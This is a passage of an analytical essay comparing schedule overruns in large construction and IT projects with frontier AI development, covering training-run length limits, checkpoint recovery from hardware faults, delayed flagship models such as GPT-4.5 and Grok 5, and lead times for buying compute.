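In 2002 the British government launched a program to give the National Health Service in England electronic patient records, appointment booking, electronic prescriptions and other systems. By September 2011, its budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion, and the government decided to dismantle it. According to Ansar and Flyvbjerg, even generous estimates put its benefits at a quarter of its cost.

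Ansar and Flyvbjerg contrast it with Apple's development of the iPod, a music player introduced in 2001, into the iPhone by 2007. They consider the two efforts similar in money, staff and duration. Both count as information technology, so a forecaster who looked only at that label would have made the same prediction for both.

Their explanation is that the health service tried to reach its goal all at once, while Apple started with a device that did one thing and added to it. Apple had also worked with Motorola on a phone that did badly, and it used what it learned in the iPhone. The first iPhone had three apps and sold 1.39 million units at launch. The health service had to make systems work across a whole country before it could get the full benefit.

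The comparison works better as an illustration than as a test. Ansar and Flyvbjerg already knew the outcomes when they chose a famous failure and one of the most successful products in history. Many companies must have started with a small device in 2001 and failed. Ansar and Flyvbjerg also give no planned dates for the iPhone, so the example is evidence about success but not about delay.

It would also have been difficult to tell the two projects apart in advance. The plan for the health service program listed separate systems, so someone in 2002 could reasonably have called it modular. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) classes the program as bespoke and slow, but the paper came out ten years after the government abandoned it. Apple also had an advantage that had little to do with modularity. It could decide what the first iPhone would do and leave the rest for later, while the health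 service had already promised hospitals and patients a particular set of functions.

### What puts a project in one class or another

Labels such as "software" and "construction" are poor guides to delay if projects within each class can be organised so differently. The planners of the Madrid Metro's expansion, for example, gave every station the same modular design, even though tunnelling under a city seems highly bespoke. According to Oxford's Saïd Business School, the project beat industry averages for cost and completion time.

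Repeated units are the most visible sign of a project that can avoid long delays, but they need to be similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next. A construction firm that built a hundred different buildings would get plenty of practice but little of the gain that Wright measured in aircraft.

A delay also does less harm if the owner can use part of the project before the rest is ready. Tesla divided its battery factory in Nevada into 21 blocks, each of which could operate as soon as it was finished. Flyvbjerg reports that construction began in late 2014 and that the first part of the factory was in production by the third quarter of 2015. A conventional factory of that size normally takes five to seven years to start production. A delay to the last block would have held up only part of the factory's output.

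Loose coupling limits how far a fault can spread. Planet Labs makes small satellites from standard parts, and each costs less than $1 million, including launch and operation. In 2014 it lost 26 of them when a rocket exploded, but according to Flyvbjerg it replaced them quickly and its business hardly suffered. The satellites did not depend on each other except during the launch, when they were all on the same rocket.

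A data center contains thousands of nearly identical racks of chips, and Flyvbjerg groups server farms with wind farms as things an owner can expand one unit at a time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also name data centers as a modular project type, but they have no data on them yet, so the low risk of data centers is still a prediction. However, the racks all depend on the same grid connection, and one late transformer can leave a whole building without power.

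A training run is more tightly coupled than the wider program, since a fault in one chip can hold up the others. A developer can sell one model while it trains the next, and a failed run does not damage the model already on sale. But each new frontier model usually differs from the last in size and design, so the staff repeat a procedure more than a product. SpaceX was in a similar position as it moved from the small Falcon 1 to much larger rockets, which makes it a better precedent for an AI developer than a solar farm or a reactor. That precedent suggests that a developer will work quickly and still miss most of its dates.

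## How short training cycles are

An AI program repeats several kinds of work at once. A small experiment takes hours or days, further training of an existing base model takes weeks, and pretraining a new flagship, a developer's largest model, takes months. People who reject the argument from construction delays assume that cycles are short and that a developer that misses most of its dates therefore loses little time, which is more accurate for small experiments than for flagship pretraining.

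### From experiments to flagships

Developers publish little about how long their experiments last, but the capacity of their data centers gives a rough idea. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At that rate, an experiment with 1% of GPT-4's compute would take about a day and a third on 1% of the site. On the whole site it would in theory take about 20 minutes, although training a small model could not make full use of so many chips.

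Developers spend most of their research computing money on work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. It estimates the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

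Flagship runs are much longer. Lee's figures show that GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days. The best available dates for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, are estimates by Thompson (2026), an outside commentator, in *GPT 6*. He estimates that training began around January 2026 and pretraining ended around July, roughly six months later.

By the same estimates, OpenAI had at most about two months between the end of Astra's pretraining and its release for reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), testing and launch preparation. That includes two weeks in August when it paused the reinforcement learning. OpenAI finished training GPT-5.5 in March 2026 and released it on April 23. It was slower with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later, a longer period than the training itself had taken.

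The ideas in a model can be much older than the training run that produced it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as a new base that brought together perhaps two years of research, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to "years of research and big bets". A developer that can train a model in six months may therefore need much longer to turn a new idea into a finished model.

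### How often new models come out

Release dates are easier to find than training dates. The research group Epoch AI lists release dates alongside each model's score on an index that combines results from many tests. The table covers OpenAI's main series and Claude Opus, Anthropic's series of large models.

| OpenAI release | Days since last | Score | Anthropic release | Days since last | Score |
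|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | – | 150.0 | Opus 4 (May 2025) | – | 143.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 98 | 149.6 | Opus 4.1 (Aug 2025) | 75 | 144.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 28 | 153.3 | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 111 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) | 56 | 156.2 | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 73 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 28 | 156.5 | Opus 4.7 (Apr 2026) | 70 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 49 | 158.7 | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 42 | 157.7 |
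| GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | 77 | 161.1 | Opus 5 (Jul 2026) | 57 | 161.6 |

OpenAI's releases were 56 days apart on average, and Anthropic's were 71. Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6. OpenAI then released four smaller GPT-6 models in less than eight weeks, according to its list. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out 26 days after Astra, and the company says it is nearly as intelligent at a fifth of the price. Google has released its Pro models less regularly. Gemini 3 Pro came almost eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came three months after that.

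Most of these steps were small. OpenAI gained about 1.8 points per release, compared with nearly 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so a single step is often too small to distinguish from noise. Over the whole period the gains are clear. The best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year.

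The gap between releases can also be much shorter than the time it takes to make each model. Suppose a developer needs six months per model and starts a new one every two months. It will release a model every two months, but what it learns from customers after one release can shape the whole of a later model only if it has not yet started that model. The first such model comes out six months later, after two others, so the developer's cycle of learning from customers takes six months.

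### The longest run worth starting

A flagship training run could in principle last for years, like the construction of a reactor. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) explain why developers have little reason to train for that long. They imagine a developer with a fixed chip budget and a fixed deadline for its model. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips with the same money and use newer methods that get more out of each operation.

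Call the combined rate of improvement *g*, so that the useful training a dollar buys per day grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), where *t* is the date at which the run starts. A run of length *L* that ends at the deadline *T* must start at *T* − *L*, with the chips and methods of that date. It yields

effective compute = constant × *L* × e^(*g*(*T* − *L*))

The deadline is fixed, so e^(*gT*) is the same for every choice of *L* and can join the constant. What remains is *L* × e^(−*gL*). The first factor rises as the run gets longer, while the second falls because a longer run has to start with worse chips and methods. The derivative with respect to *L* is

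(1 − *gL*) × e^(−*gL*)

which is positive while *L* is below 1/*g* and negative above it. Effective compute is therefore greatest at *L* = 1/*g*.

Sevilla and colleagues put the improvement in chips at 0.281 a year, so the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. If nothing else improved, the best length would be 3.6 years. They then added an older estimate that methods had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, or about 1.7 times each year. This adds 0.541 a year, and the best length falls to 1 ÷ 0.822, or 1.2 years.

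The estimate of how fast methods improve came from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some kinds of progress were faster. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. As continuous growth rates, these add up to about 1.4 a year, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14 months.

Treating a growing budget as another reason to wait cuts the original 1.2 years to 6.5 months. However, a developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so it doesn't need all the money before starting. When Sevilla and colleagues allowed for this in a 2026 update, they got 10.2 months using their original growth rates.

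The penalty for missing the best run length is small at first but becomes severe as the gap grows. The next table applies the formula with Epoch AI's newer rates to runs that all end on the same day.

| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 3 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 0.003% |

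A developer could train for a year instead of nine months and hardly notice the difference. A ten-year run would make no sense, because a rival with the same budget could start nine years later and finish on the same day with a far better model.

A reactor's owner gains nothing comparable by waiting. Starting late can even raise the cost, because nuclear power has a negative learning curve. If a dollar bought 1% more construction work each year, the same formula would put the longest worthwhile project at 100 years, which is too long to be a limit in practice. Reactor planners can therefore set a ten-year schedule without expecting a later starter to overtake them.

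Because the planned length of a training run is limited, so is the harm a delay can do. Even if a nine-month run overran its schedule by the same percentage as the average nuclear plant, it would finish less than six months late.

### Why real runs do not follow the formula

Developers do not choose the length of a run in the way the model describes. The model assumes that they buy the best chips available when they start, but across 95 past runs the chips were on average two and a half years old. These chips gave about half as much computing power per dollar as the best ones available. Epoch AI found something similar at the frontier. Among five recent chip designs that developers no longer use for their largest models, the median design was still used to train such models 3.9 years after it went on sale.

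This is partly because new chip designs appear only every year or two, so a developer planning a three-month run usually gets no better chips by starting a few weeks later. The developer can also reuse its chips for the next model, whereas the formula assigns their whole cost to one run. In practice, developers seem to weigh the improvement they still see during training against the customers and attention they lose by releasing late.

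These facts count against the explanation more than against the limit itself. A developer that is also in a hurry has a reason to train for less time than the formula gives, so the formula can still mark the upper limit. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeds the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months) but none of the others. This agreement is only weak evidence for the model, since many other explanations would also predict runs of less than a year.

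Another objection is that a run can absorb better methods midway. The formula treats the training method as fixed at the start, but developers sometimes adopt an improvement while a run is in progress. In the extreme case, a developer would keep its original chips but switch to every better method as soon as it appeared. It would then have less reason to wait, and the best length would be

*L* = ln(1 + *m*/*h*) ÷ *m*

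where *m* is the rate of improvement in methods and *h* the rate for chips. With Epoch AI's newer rates, this comes to about 17 months, almost twice the original limit. Real developers should fall somewhere in between, because they can change some parts of the method during a run but not all of them. Even 17 months is short compared with the schedule of a reactor.

### The largest runs are the least repeated

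Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 models, that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. If the trend continues, training time will reach the limit around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies a training time of just under seven months for a model released in September 2026, close to Thompson's estimate of six months for Astra's pretraining.

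The runs are also getting larger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest yet and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. PC Gamer reported plans to bring about four times as much hardware online. A developer that needs most of its best chips for one run cannot start many others of that size at the same time.

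These trends weaken the claim that AI training is highly repetitive. A developer that trained one flagship at a time, for nine months each, would need seven and a half years to train ten. Until GPT-5, each new generation of GPT models was also roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the staff, a run a hundred times larger than any they had managed before must have felt quite like a one-off project.

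More recently, GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold growth. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025. GPT-5.5, which had a new base model, followed 14 months later, and Astra came little more than four months after that. If Thompson's dates are right, OpenAI began training Astra about two months before it finished training GPT-5.5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a developer can sometimes repeat its largest projects sooner than the length of a training run suggests.

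Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs reach their length limit, developers that want to maintain that growth will have to add chips faster, at one site or several. They would then depend even more on data centers opening on time.

### Small runs as rehearsals

Developers can learn much of what they need to know about a flagship run before they start it. A language model's errors in predicting text tend to fall in a regular way as its size, data and compute increase, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to train.

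Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and have error scores of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10%. If the pattern holds for two more tenfold increases, a run of 10,000 units will reach about 2.62. The three small runs together use 111 units, or just over 1% of the compute of the large run. If a different mixture of data gives a lower error curve, the researchers can choose it before starting the large run. During that run, they can compare its progress with the prediction and look for a fault if it falls behind.

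Practice runs are growing too. Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's run took. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours. A run of that size, once OpenAI's flagship, would then be a modest experiment. So although a developer starts few flagship runs, its staff may have practised many times on runs as large as the flagships of a few years earlier. ITER's builders had no such practice with its 440-tonne wedges, and building a small copy would probably not have shown them that the edges would be misshapen.

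The method has limits, since a curve fitted to prediction errors does not predict how useful the finished model will be. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. A small run also tests a model's design more thoroughly than it tests the machine that will train the full model. Some problems arise only when 100,000 chips work together, and the first run on a new cluster is often the first chance to find them.

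## What a failed training run costs

A developer may lose a few minutes if a chip breaks during a training run, but may lose months of work and hundreds of millions of dollars if the run finishes and the model disappoints. The claim that failures are cheap to retry is therefore much more accurate for broken chips than for disappointing models.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

The chips in a large run have to combine their results before any can continue, so a single failed chip usually stops the rest. To limit the lost work, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and whatever else is needed to resume training. After a failure, it loads the latest checkpoint onto working machines and continues from there. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model on 60 machines, reports that the team kept four more in reserve and had hardware problems almost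 every week.

A failure can happen at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. Training also stands still during the restart:

expected loss per failure = *T*/2 + *R*

where *T* is the time between checkpoints and *R* is the restart time. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, gives the example of a job that saves every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart. Each failure costs it half an hour on average, so with a failure every three hours it loses about a sixth of its time.

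Meta published an unusually detailed record of training interruptions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours. Meta's engineers had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the other 419. If each stop took 15 minutes, the total loss would be 116.5 hours out of 1,296, or 9%. This is consistent with Meta's report that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Only three stops required significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

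Saving more often reduces the work at risk, but each save has a cost. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that checkpoints are too large to write to disk within one training step, and that frequent saving significantly slows training. If each save holds up training for a time *C*, and failures arrive every *M* on average, the share of time lost is roughly

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). If a save takes 10 seconds and a failure comes every three hours, the best interval between saves is just under 8 minutes, and saving and lost work take up about 4% of the time. If failures come ten times as often, that share rises to about 14%. The restart term *R*/*M* grows faster, in proportion to the failure rate. With 10-minute restarts, it rises from 6% of the time to 56%.

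Losses of this kind are at least easy to plan for. Suppose each of Meta's 466 stops lost an average of 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, independently of the others. The expected total loss would be 116.5 hours, with a standard deviation of only about five and a half hours. No single interruption could dominate the total the way one disastrous reactor project dominates an average. If most faults are small and unrelated, a developer can therefore add 10% to its schedule and expect to be about right.

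### Larger clusters

Interruptions used to waste much more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a case in which failures wasted 56% of the total time. It also reports that Meta's OPT-175B, an older model trained on 992 chips, had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. The waste was partly because people had to restart jobs themselves. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer whose staff handled every failure manually in the early months and lost a substantial amount of training as a result. They later added a feature that saves the current state before a job ends.

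The next table shows the share of elapsed time spent on useful training in more recent work, and how long a run needing 90 days of useful training would take at each rate.

| Training job | Chips | Useful share of time | Calendar days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,000 | over 90% | under 100 |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% | 93 or more |
| Meta (2026) | 32,000 | 95–97% | 93–95 |
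| Meta (2026), restarting the whole cluster | 100,000 | 44% | 205 |
| Meta (2026), restarting one group | 100,000 | 80% | 113 |

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reached its figure over a three-month job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) attributes this partly to removing suspicious machines quickly, without first identifying the exact part that failed. This may remove a few healthy machines along with the faulty ones, but it keeps thousands of others from sitting idle during a diagnosis.

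*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. It estimates that something fails every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, partly because the chips have to reconnect, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, which gives the 44%.

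Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, copying the current parameters from neighbouring groups, while the others keep training. This reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. Both the original share and the 80% were calculated from failure rates and measured recovery times, not taken from a completed run. Salpekar and colleagues checked the effect on model quality with only 256 chips.

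A developer that planned for 95% and got 44% would need 205 days instead of 95, a 116% delay that is well above the average for nuclear plants. Interruptions waste little time because engineers have repeatedly reduced the delays they cause, but a large enough increase in cluster size can reverse that progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips, so this is already a practical problem.

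### Faults that nobody notices

The formula for the expected loss assumes that the software detects a failure immediately. If a fault corrupts the model and training continues for a time *D* before anyone notices, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the fault:

expected loss = *D* + *T*/2 + *R*

If staff find a corruption three weeks after it began, they lose at least three weeks of training, no matter how often the software saves. They also need time to find the cause, because otherwise the same fault may spoil the second attempt.

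In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. These errors weaken the assumption that interruptions are unrelated, since one bad machine can cause several.

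Software faults can be harder to find than hardware faults because replacing a machine does not remove them. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises a company podcast in which OpenAI staff discussed one such fault in the GPT-4.5 run. The run had several problems with seemingly different symptoms, and the engineers voted on the likely cause. The option with the fewest votes was correct: a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. According to podcast quotations in *GPT-4.5*, a set of online notes, the bug was easy to dismiss because it caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps.

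Stopping at every warning sign would also be expensive. When asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, the team said about half the time.

Other faults slow a run without stopping it. Vashishtha describes a firmware update that lowered the power limit on each chip. The update passed every test of individual components but made a standard training benchmark 5% slower. Vashishtha's team caught it before release and lost three days. If nobody had noticed, the slowdown would have added four or five days to a 90-day run.

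### GPT-4.5 and the wait for GPT-5

OpenAI staff prepared for about a year before the main GPT-4.5 training run and did several very large trial runs, but they still started with unresolved issues. The chips were new and failed often at first, and the run needed more of them than any one cluster had, so OpenAI trained across several clusters. At one point the team's status tracker showed two years remaining. It took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort to finish.

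*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's project to build GPT-5, code-named Orion, had missed its expected date of mid-2024. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected to see the model then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. Each one hit new problems, and the results fell short of what the researchers had hoped for.

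OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about eight months after the expected date. It cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, the company's existing model, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, nevertheless told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was proof that scaling could continue. The two assessments are compatible, because a larger model can improve by as much as researchers predicted and still be too expensive for most uses.

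In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI released a model it thought worthy of that name in August 2025, about 14 months later than expected. The project began around early 2023, so it was originally expected to take roughly 15 months. It overran by about 50% if we count to the release of GPT-4.5, which is close to the nuclear average, and by over 90% if we count to GPT-5. These figures are rough, because an investor's expectation is not a proper baseline, but they give little reason to think that AI developers keep to their schedules.

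Seetharaman put the cost of each large run at about half a billion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion, so half a billion is plausible. That would be a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, so a failed run would be a serious loss, but OpenAI could afford another.

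### How an older model filled the gap

OpenAI kept releasing better models during the delay because it could keep training the ones it already had. A base model is a file, so developers can copy it, train the copy further and return to the original if the result is poor.

In September 2024, when Orion was already late, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Epoch AI presumes that they were built on GPT-4o and its smaller version, using 1% to 30% as much computation as the base models. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5, doing more post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

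Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for $22 million instead of $202 million. The exact ratio is uncertain and varies by task. Epoch AI thinks applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken too much time or too much computing power for experiments, while OpenAI's competitors were moving ahead. OpenAI had hoped for some such use, since it described GPT-4.5 at its release as a stronger foundation for later reasoning models.

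At least one very expensive training run failed to produce what OpenAI wanted, but the company's program did not stall. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. If they are right, the gap lasted almost two years, until GPT-5.5 arrived with a new base model in April 2026. During that gap, OpenAI released everything from its first reasoning models to GPT-5.4, and the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose more than twice as fast as before.

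It is harder to say how much of this was luck. Reasoning methods became available just when OpenAI needed them, and scaling them up took relatively little compute because developers had previously used about a hundred times as much for pretraining as for post-training. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. A developer whose flagship model fails when post-training already uses a lot of compute will have less room to recover this way. OpenAI went back to very large pretraining runs, and *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had overcome its problems with them by August 2026.

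### Behemoth, Gemini 3.5 Pro and Grok 5

Meta had a similar disappointment with Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family. It planned internally to release Behemoth in April 2025, at its first conference for AI developers. It then postponed the release, first to June and then to "fall or later", according to RTÉ, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff doubted that it was enough better than earlier versions to justify a release. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* also mentions unspecified training problems. Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) points out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders could learn of the delay only through leaks.

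Meta had already released two smaller Llama 4 models in April when it delayed Behemoth. But The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* treated the delay as a sign of a wider problem, and Epoch AI noted that Behemoth did not clearly outperform rivals' best models despite its very large training run. Meta's later models belong to a different series, Muse Spark. Of the recent cases, this is probably the closest to a stalled program, because the smaller models did not make up for the missing flagship the way OpenAI's reasoning models did.

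Kan and colleagues say that Google quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and released a smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, as a stopgap. They had heard industry rumours that the cancelled model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was already more than half a year old. They blamed staff departures and Google's decisions about who got its chips, so the training run may not have been at fault. They gave Google no chance of catching up with the leaders, but it has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, so the cancellation did not end its program.

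Grok 5, from SpaceX's AI division, is the most delayed of all. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the model was due in the first quarter of 2026 and was still unreleased in early December. Elon Musk had described it in detail in November 2025, at most four and a half months before the planned release. Nearly thirteen months had passed by early December, a slip of more than 180%. That is as large as ITER's slip measured from its founding treaty, but work on Grok 5 presumably began before Musk's announcement, which would make the true percentage smaller. Musk's dates for rockets were also very optimistic.

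It is not clear that any Grok 5 training run failed. Engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models, which could account for much of the delay. The company was behind its rivals but continued to develop its Grok 4 series, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were in testing by December. Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months.

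Some models are late because the developer chose to pause, and they don't belong with these cases. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safety and security.

### Retrying a run and repairing a reactor

After a fault, engineers can return a whole training run to an earlier state by loading a checkpoint. ITER's builders could not restore their misshapen wedges and cracked cooling pipes this way, so assembly had to wait for the repairs. Repairs are harder still if a defective part is sealed inside a finished reactor, because workers have to reach it without damaging the parts around it. Unlike an AI developer with an older model, the owner of a half-finished reactor also has no earlier version to improve and sell in the meantime.

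The closest equivalent in AI is a mistake made at the start of a run, such as a poor choice of design or data. Every checkpoint then contains the mistake, and only a new run can remove it. The developer still keeps its chips, its software and what it learned from the failure. Retraining can also become much easier with time. OpenAI's staff said that their experience with GPT-4.5 had made a model like GPT-4 far easier to retrain.

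A new run still needs chips that are free for months. If the developer has only one large cluster, a second attempt uses time that would have gone to training the next model or to experiments for improving it. SpaceX's AI division, by contrast, was training seven models at once at a single site in April 2026, including two very large ones, so if one had failed, it would still have had the others.

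Developers that share a computer may have to wait to restart an interrupted run. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a new supercomputer. Once the machine had opened to other users, every restarted job had to queue until enough of the machine was free. This wait is part of the restart time *R* in the earlier formula. If a job ran for a day between failures and then waited 12 hours to restart, it would lose a third of its time to waiting, even with perfect checkpoints.

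Money also limits how often a lab can repeat a whole run. Another attempt at a model like GPT-4.5 would cost half a billion dollars, nearly half of the €1 billion that Europe's new joint laboratory is starting with.

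## When compute can be bought off the shelf

A developer with half a billion dollars can pay for another training run only if someone has chips to sell or rent. Whether it can buy compute off the shelf depends mainly on how much it needs and how soon.

A product is off the shelf for a particular buyer if it passes four tests:

1. It is a standard product that many customers use.
2. Sellers have it in stock.
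3. Delivery is quick relative to the buyer's project.
4. The order is small relative to the market.

Office cable passes all four tests, while ITER's superconducting magnets passed none. Delivery time and order size depend on the buyer as well as the product, so the same chip can be off the shelf for a university but not for OpenAI.

Single chips are close to a standard product. Most AI developers use chips designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2026, 34 providers were advertising its H100, a 2022 model, for rent at a median of $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 figure comes from an index of actual deals. Nodal Exchange (2026), which runs a market in electricity contracts, plans to offer futures based on chip rental prices. Such contracts make sense only if buyers and sellers agree on what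 an hour of a given chip is.

A large cluster is less standard, because its value depends on how well the chips are connected. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites because the chips did not match and data took too long to travel between them. Twenty groups of 5,000 chips in different places are therefore a poor substitute for one cluster of 100,000, although OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

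### From renting chips to building factories

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with a developer's compute spending. The last column below compares each lead time with a six-month training run, roughly the length of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining.

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time | Multiple of a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero | 0 |
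| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year | 1 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2–4 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 4–6 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 4 |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 8–10 |

Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips. Epoch AI gives the example of Google Cloud, which accepted reservations between six hours and three days ahead. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, the same order of magnitude as the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. Renting those chips for two months would cost about $4 million at the prices actually paid in October 2026. An order of this size normally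 passes all four tests.

Developers that need tens of thousands of chips often buy them. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips to expand a research cluster. The chips are still a standard product, but they take as long to arrive as the training run will last. This wait need not delay the project, because a developer that orders its chips at the start of a year of preparation, like OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, will have them months before it needs them.

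A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips often can't buy its compute off the shelf, because it needs a new data center to house them. In Epoch AI's table, the need for a new building starts somewhere between $1 billion and $3 billion. The developer can still order standard chips, but hardly anyone keeps an empty building with enough power for them. Construction takes one to two years, longer than most preparation for a training run, so the building is likely to be on the critical path. SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that was exceptional.

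The next step up is a site with more than a million chips and over a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta expected its Hyperion site to take four or five years. Epoch AI chose a shorter typical figure because developers can open such sites one building at a time. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI again assumed a time near the low end because AI companies have the money and motivation to remove some obstacles.

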